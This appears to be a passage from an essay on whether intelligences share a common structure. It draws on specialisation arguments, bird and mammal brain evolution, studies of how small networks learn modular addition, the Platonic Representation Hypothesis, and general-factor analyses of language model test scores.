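One reply is that there are good general theories of fitness too. Suppose that in a species that reproduces by copying itself, carriers of a new gene leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 10 per cent each generation, so carriers go from one in a hundred to half the population in just under fifty generations. This holds for bacteria and yeast alike, whatever the gene does. A theory of intelligence might likewise give exact laws for some things and leave others unexplained. Ngo could answer that the equation doesn't predict which genes will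 be useful, and that a theory of intelligence with the same gap would be little help in designing a mind.

### Szabo's specialists

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money, doubts that there is any general ability to explain. For centuries, people have handed their abilities over to machines one at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, and later others such as accounting and typesetting. Each improved very quickly for a while, but Szabo saw no such growth in intelligence as a whole. He compared this to a modern economy, which depends on extreme specialisation. Even if someone built a general intelligence, he argued, specialised machines would soundly beat it in the market.

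He also thought that machine learning could succeed only where computers could simulate the world accurately. A program can evolve better electrical circuits, for example, because it can test each design in simulation. He was right that most of the world is much harder to simulate. But language models can learn instead from the enormous written record of what people have observed and thought.

The economic argument doesn't show that general ability is impossible or even rare. A plumber and a lawyer would each do the other's job badly, but as children they could probably have learned either trade. So an economy full of specialists may depend on a general ability to learn.

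Specialized systems aren't always cheaper than general ones, either. Deutsch pointed out to Pinker that washing machines used to have custom-built electronics, until general-purpose chips became so cheap that it was easier to program one. Pinker, whose view is close to Szabo's, answered that it would be unwise to play video games on the chip in your washing machine. He also thought it was a mistake to hope that ChatGPT would eventually drive. Whether a general or a specialized system is better seems to depend on the job. One language model can now write code, translate and discuss the law, tasks that Szabo would have left to separate programs.

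The view that there are only specialised abilities, which LeCun's remarks about human intelligence resemble, is a poor account of how minds work. It excludes almost nothing, because even a thermostat has a specialised ability, and it doesn't explain how any of these abilities work.

A collection of specialists might also need a less specialised part to choose among them. In the discussion below the Conscious Entities post, a commenter called Scott imagined researchers who give up on general intelligence and connect many special-purpose programs. They add a program that recognises the kind of problem and calls on the right solver. Sometimes it picks the wrong solver, which happens to solve the problem anyway, so they add another program that notices these lucky results and keeps them. Scott asked when the assembly would begin to resemble a general intelligence. Whatever the answer, other researchers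 with a different set of solvers would also need some way of matching problems to them.

### Different parts, shared needs

Even if intelligence has many parts that work differently and no single principle, different intelligences could still have those parts in common. A heart pumps blood and a lung exchanges gases, and studying one won't tell you much about how the other works. But every mammal needs both, so a vet who understands them already knows a good deal about a mammal she has never seen.

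Mammals inherited their hearts and lungs from common ancestors, so they show only that things with many parts can share a common structure. To find out what animals need, we have to compare more distantly related ones. Insects have no lungs, and air reaches their tissues through fine tubes. Flatworms have neither lungs nor a heart, because they are thin enough for oxygen to seep in through the skin. Large, active animals all have some way of moving oxygen to tissues that seepage can't reach. They need it because of their size, whatever organs they use.

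Intelligences might likewise share no single component but all need to perform certain functions. Candidates include Deutsch's guessing and criticism, and deciding which problem to work on. A lookup table can do without these functions. To find out whether systems that could really be built need them, we can look inside several with no common ancestor and check whether something in each performs them.

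## Evidence from brains and trained networks

All animals on Earth are related, so none is a completely independent example of intelligence. But some are such distant relatives that their intelligence must have evolved separately. Salamon and colleagues list cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), the crow family, parrots, elephants and primates as animals capable of complex learning. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses resembled a flatworm, and they infer that evolution can get from such an animal to complex learning fairly easily.

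The blog post *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* goes further. The blogger notes that primates, cephalopods and birds have differently built brains, yet all solve complex problems, use tools and communicate, and that people can often understand what a crow or an octopus is doing. They conjecture that any system with enough computing power will inevitably develop this familiar kind of intelligence. But computing power isn't enough by itself, since a laptop running payroll software doesn't become intelligent when it gets a faster chip.

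A crow that hooks food out of a tube, a chimpanzee that fishes for termites with a twig and an octopus that opens a jar all get food they couldn't otherwise reach. These similarities are consistent with the deflationary claim because they are similarities in behaviour. To test the claim, we have to compare the animals' neural circuits and ask whether similar circuits evolved separately or came from a shared ancestor.

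### Birds and mammals

In both birds and mammals, learning and problem solving depend heavily on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of a mammal's pallium is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. In birds, the neurons sit in clusters instead, many of them in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), which reptiles also have. According to *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, biologists have long claimed that the neocortex and the DVR serve similar functions in sensation and behaviour.

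Some of the wiring in bird and mammal brains is also similar. In zebra finches, certain neurons receive input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and express genes such as *Rorβ*. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* likens them to the neurons in the fourth layer of the mammalian neocortex. Birds and mammals also both arrange sensory signals as a map of the body, and fibres in the bird pallium mark out columns like those in the neocortex.

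*Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* describes these similarities and also two differences. A class of neurons that connects areas within the forebrain sends more feedback to other neurons in birds than in mammals. The neurons that receive sensory signals in the bird DVR also connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps select movements. The paper treats these differences as evidence of multiple realisation. That seems fair for the detailed wiring, but an animal could have an extra connection to the striatum and still process sensory signals in much the same way.

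Biologists disagree about how much of the resemblance between bird and mammal brains was inherited from a common ancestor. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections, maps and functions of the neocortex back to the earliest vertebrates. If that is right, common descent explains much of the resemblance. But the DVR and the neocortex grow from different compartments of the embryo's pallium. According to *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality*, comparisons of more than 5,000 genes also mostly fail to match adult regions in the two groups.

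Both sides could be partly right. Birds and mammals may have inherited the same sensory pathway into the forebrain, and early mammals may have redirected the end of it into their growing neocortex. Any similar processing at the pathway's two destinations could still have evolved separately.

If similar circuits did evolve in two different places, that would support Block's view that there are only a few good ways to do such jobs. But it would be only modest evidence about intelligence in general, because both circuits evolved from the same kinds of neurons, genes and incoming signals. Similar circuits in an octopus would be much stronger evidence, because its ancestors separated from ours long before the pallium existed and most of its neurons are in its arms.

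### The clock and the pizza

Artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains because researchers can train as many as they like and record everything inside them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, in this case 59. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

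Each network had to learn how to do the sums, including where to place the numbers from 0 to 58 in an abstract space. Most of them placed the numbers around a circle, but they didn't all use the circle in the same way.

Some networks used a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already discovered, now called the clock, which adds numbers by adding angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

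Other networks used a new method, the pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers on a clock face. On a clock, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both come to 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every pair with the same answer has its midpoint on the same line, and each answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, as if it were finding a slice of pizza.

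This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough to cause mistakes. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues let a pizza network use only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

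A network gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest, so the two methods can give the same answers while producing different scores. In the pizza method, the score for the right answer should be lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite, whereas in the clock method the distance between them shouldn't matter. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the distance matters a lot. The value was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for another. When they isolated single circles in the first network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

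The two networks had nearly the same design but differed in attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. The clock method requires multiplication, which adjustable attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention learned the pizza method, which needs only simpler operations. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others learned more complicated methods that didn't use circles at all. So even on a task this small, similar networks can learn the same behaviour by different methods, which looks like good evidence for the deflationary claim.

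### Two methods or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. They base this method on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders.

We can work out 10 + 3 on a clock this way by doing two easier sums. Dividing 10 and 3 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer has to be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing them by 4 leaves remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Dividing 5 by 4 leaves 1, so the answer also has to be 1, 5 or 9, and the only number on both lists is 1.

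This works because 12 is 3 times 4. The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but McCracken and colleagues found that the networks do something similar with looser lists. Suppose the answer is 20. One group of neurons might respond to 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, which are neighbours on one circle. Another might respond to 45, 3, 20, 37 and 54, which are neighbours on a circle where each number is 17 more than the one before, starting again from 0 after 58. Only 20 is in both lists. The lists in real networks are much longer, so it takes more of them to single out the answer. The network adds up the responses, and the right answer gets the highest total.

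They tested this on networks of several designs, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the activity of nearly every neuron rose and fell in a smooth wave around one of the circles. When they replaced every neuron in the networks without attention with an idealised wave, the networks still got every sum right. The later layers of networks with attention needed a mixture of more complicated waves.

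McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network needs only a few circles, and that how many it needs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number it divides by. Most of the networks they trained followed this pattern. The exceptions were single-layer networks with no learned arrangement of the numbers, which used every possible circle (29 when dividing by 59). They don't know why adding a layer changes this.

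Whether the clock and the pizza share a structure therefore depends on how closely we look. In their individual steps they differ, since the clock adds angles and the pizza averages positions. At a coarser level, both narrow down the answer with overlapping groups of numbers. McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to a single search procedure that two programmers write with different data structures. At the coarsest level, the methods share only their answers.

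This description is specific enough to exclude some ways of doing the sums. A programmer would normally add the two numbers and subtract 59 if the total was 59 or more. A lookup table could store all 3,481 answers. Neither method uses circles or overlapping groups. The description also predicts how many circles a network will use for sums that nobody has tried yet. So it identifies a structure shared by a class of trained networks, but not by everything that can add.

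The evidence covers only modular addition, and the fate of an earlier proposal gives reason for caution. McCracken and colleagues recount that Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had proposed a different universal method, meant to cover both modular addition and the shuffling of lists. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on shuffling and found that they used another method. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their own account will cover both tasks and many related ones.

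### Do large networks see the same world?

A trained network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even when one network has learned only from pictures and another only from text. They suggested that all these networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality.

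Researchers can compare which inputs each network treats as similar, but they can't compare the numbers directly, because one network may use 768 of them for each input and another 5,000. In the main test, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model placed nearest. If three of the ten matched, the score for that pair was 0.3, and the final score was the average over all pairs. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

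They found that better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the agreement was low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one typical pair of models and got a score of 0.135, which means that the models shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the measures favour large networks. When representations contain thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand inputs, some measures show similarities by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger networks have more layers, which makes a lucky match more likely.

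To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance, so they counted only similarity above that level. The correction reduced the correlation between one popular measure of overall similarity and how good the language model was from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close to each other, but not in how far apart they represent things.

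Koepke and colleagues also questioned the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. With millions of pictures, its nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers searched among 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

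The larger collection is a harder test for any pair of networks, but that doesn't explain the result, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Short captions don't fully explain it either. Longer captions improved the agreement between pictures and text, but the improvement stopped at around 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. The agreement on broad categories remained, as the score stayed steady when the number of neighbours was kept at one per cent of the collection.

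Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. Agreement with the vision model levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two older tests of ordinary language.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues, in reply to Gröger and colleagues, that the shared structure isn't only local. The paper compares which inputs would be joined in each network if all the inputs were connected using as little string as possible. The joined pairs matched more closely between better models, even after the correction for chance. When the pieces of string also had to be about the same length, the match weakened and the trend flattened.

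Much of this dispute is about what should count as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't judge the hypothesis until we specify this. If we ignore every difference that stretching, squashing and rotating could remove, two networks that represent each input with more numbers than there are inputs will nearly always match. Hardly any will match if we require distances to be exactly the same. The interesting cases lie in between, as with the clock and the pizza. So far the evidence supports a shared arrangement of broad categories, which is more than the deflationary claim allows but much less than a shared picture of reality.

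### A proof, under ideal conditions

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proved a version of the hypothesis. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give the two inputs in a pair similar representations, while keeping its representations from all becoming the same.

The choice of pairs strongly affects what a network learns. Two crops from one photograph share its lighting and camera angle, so a network will learn to represent those features, which no caption could match. Two photographs taken at different times from different places may share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun proved that if a picture network and a text network learn from pairs that are related in the same way in the world, they will end up with the same representation apart from a rotation, like two copies of a map held at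 different angles.

The proof assumes that every picture and every caption completely determines the situation it describes, that training finds the best possible solution, and that there is only one such solution apart from rotations. Real captions leave most things out. But the theory was a useful guide to training. On the Wikipedia test, a small text model trained on pairs of good descriptions scored 0.184. The best ordinary language model tested scored 0.154, though it was about 660 times as large.

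Even 0.184 means that fewer than two neighbours out of ten match, and that figure comes from the small collection that Koepke and colleagues consider too easy. The theorem also makes the convergence look less inevitable than Huh and colleagues suggested. Two networks agree because their designers gave them pairs that reflect the same relationships. Networks that learn from different relationships can end up with different representations, even if they observe the same world.

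### One ability behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman suggested that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated because a general factor, *g*, contributes to all of them. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Salamon and colleagues, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test scores. The paper also cites a 1993 study that reported evidence for such a factor in rats.

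Language models show the same pattern more strongly. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation among 591 models, as described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten widely used tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five tests. For creativity, *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models.

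These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because they mostly reflect how strongly the scores are correlated and don't show why. With five tests, the largest factor would account for 20 per cent even if the scores were unrelated. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.4, it would account for 52 per cent, because the share is (1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5. A correlation of 0.875 would give 90 per cent.

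A single general ability could explain this pattern, but in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many independent abilities could also produce it. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test draws on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the largest factor will account for about 55 per cent of the variation, which is well within the range found in humans, even though the example includes no general ability.

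Language models' abilities may be correlated for a simpler reason. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with larger vocabularies tend to run faster, because they are older. Similarly, newer and larger language models are better at almost everything. An earlier analysis of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

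A general factor also describes differences between systems. It could exist even if every system worked differently, as long as whatever made one better at some tasks also made it better at others. And if all the systems worked the same way and were equally good, there would be no variation for a factor to explain. So the high percentages for language models are weak evidence about whether intelligences share a common structure.

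### How independent are the examples?

Resemblance between two systems is good evidence of a general principle only if nothing else explains it. Language models are likely to resemble each other anyway, because most are transformers, a single type of network, and learn by similar methods from much the same text. People wrote nearly all of that text, so it isn't surprising that the models often seem familiar. The blogger who proposed that intelligence always takes the same form acknowledges this problem, and wonders how anyone could train a large model without a human bias.

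Koepke and colleagues say that even vision models and language models, which look more independent, should agree on broad categories because their internet training data overlap. People choose what to photograph and what to write about. A photographer who uploads ten pictures of dogs and captions each one has grouped dogs together in the training data for both models.

Counting more models doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence. Many of the 156 models in the analysis of test scores are presumably versions of one another, from a fairly small number of companies, so they aren't independent cases.

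The training process itself may also favour similar solutions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows mathematically that the usual training can give a simplified kind of network perfectly matching representations, even though most equally good solutions to the task don't match. If this carries over to larger networks, their resemblance is evidence of how people train networks, and much less of what the task requires.

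No engineer designed animals, which gives them an advantage over trained networks as evidence, but they all started with neurons. Salamon and colleagues mention an argument that nervous systems may have needed a very unlikely coincidence to evolve. Even if nervous systems were extremely rare in the universe, we would see them on our planet, because we wouldn't be here to look without them. Intelligence on Earth could therefore be unusual in ways that comparing octopuses with crows would not reveal.

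Researchers could get more independent examples by training networks of very different designs on data that people had little part in producing, such as readings from weather satellites or recordings of whales, and seeing whether the same structures appear. They could also compare the circuits that octopuses and crows use for tasks both can do. Agreement in these cases would be better evidence than agreement among any number of similar language models, at least about intelligences that evolution or training produces.

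Even if every brain and network examined had the same structure, that would not show that all possible minds share it, because Block's lookup table would still be a possible exception.
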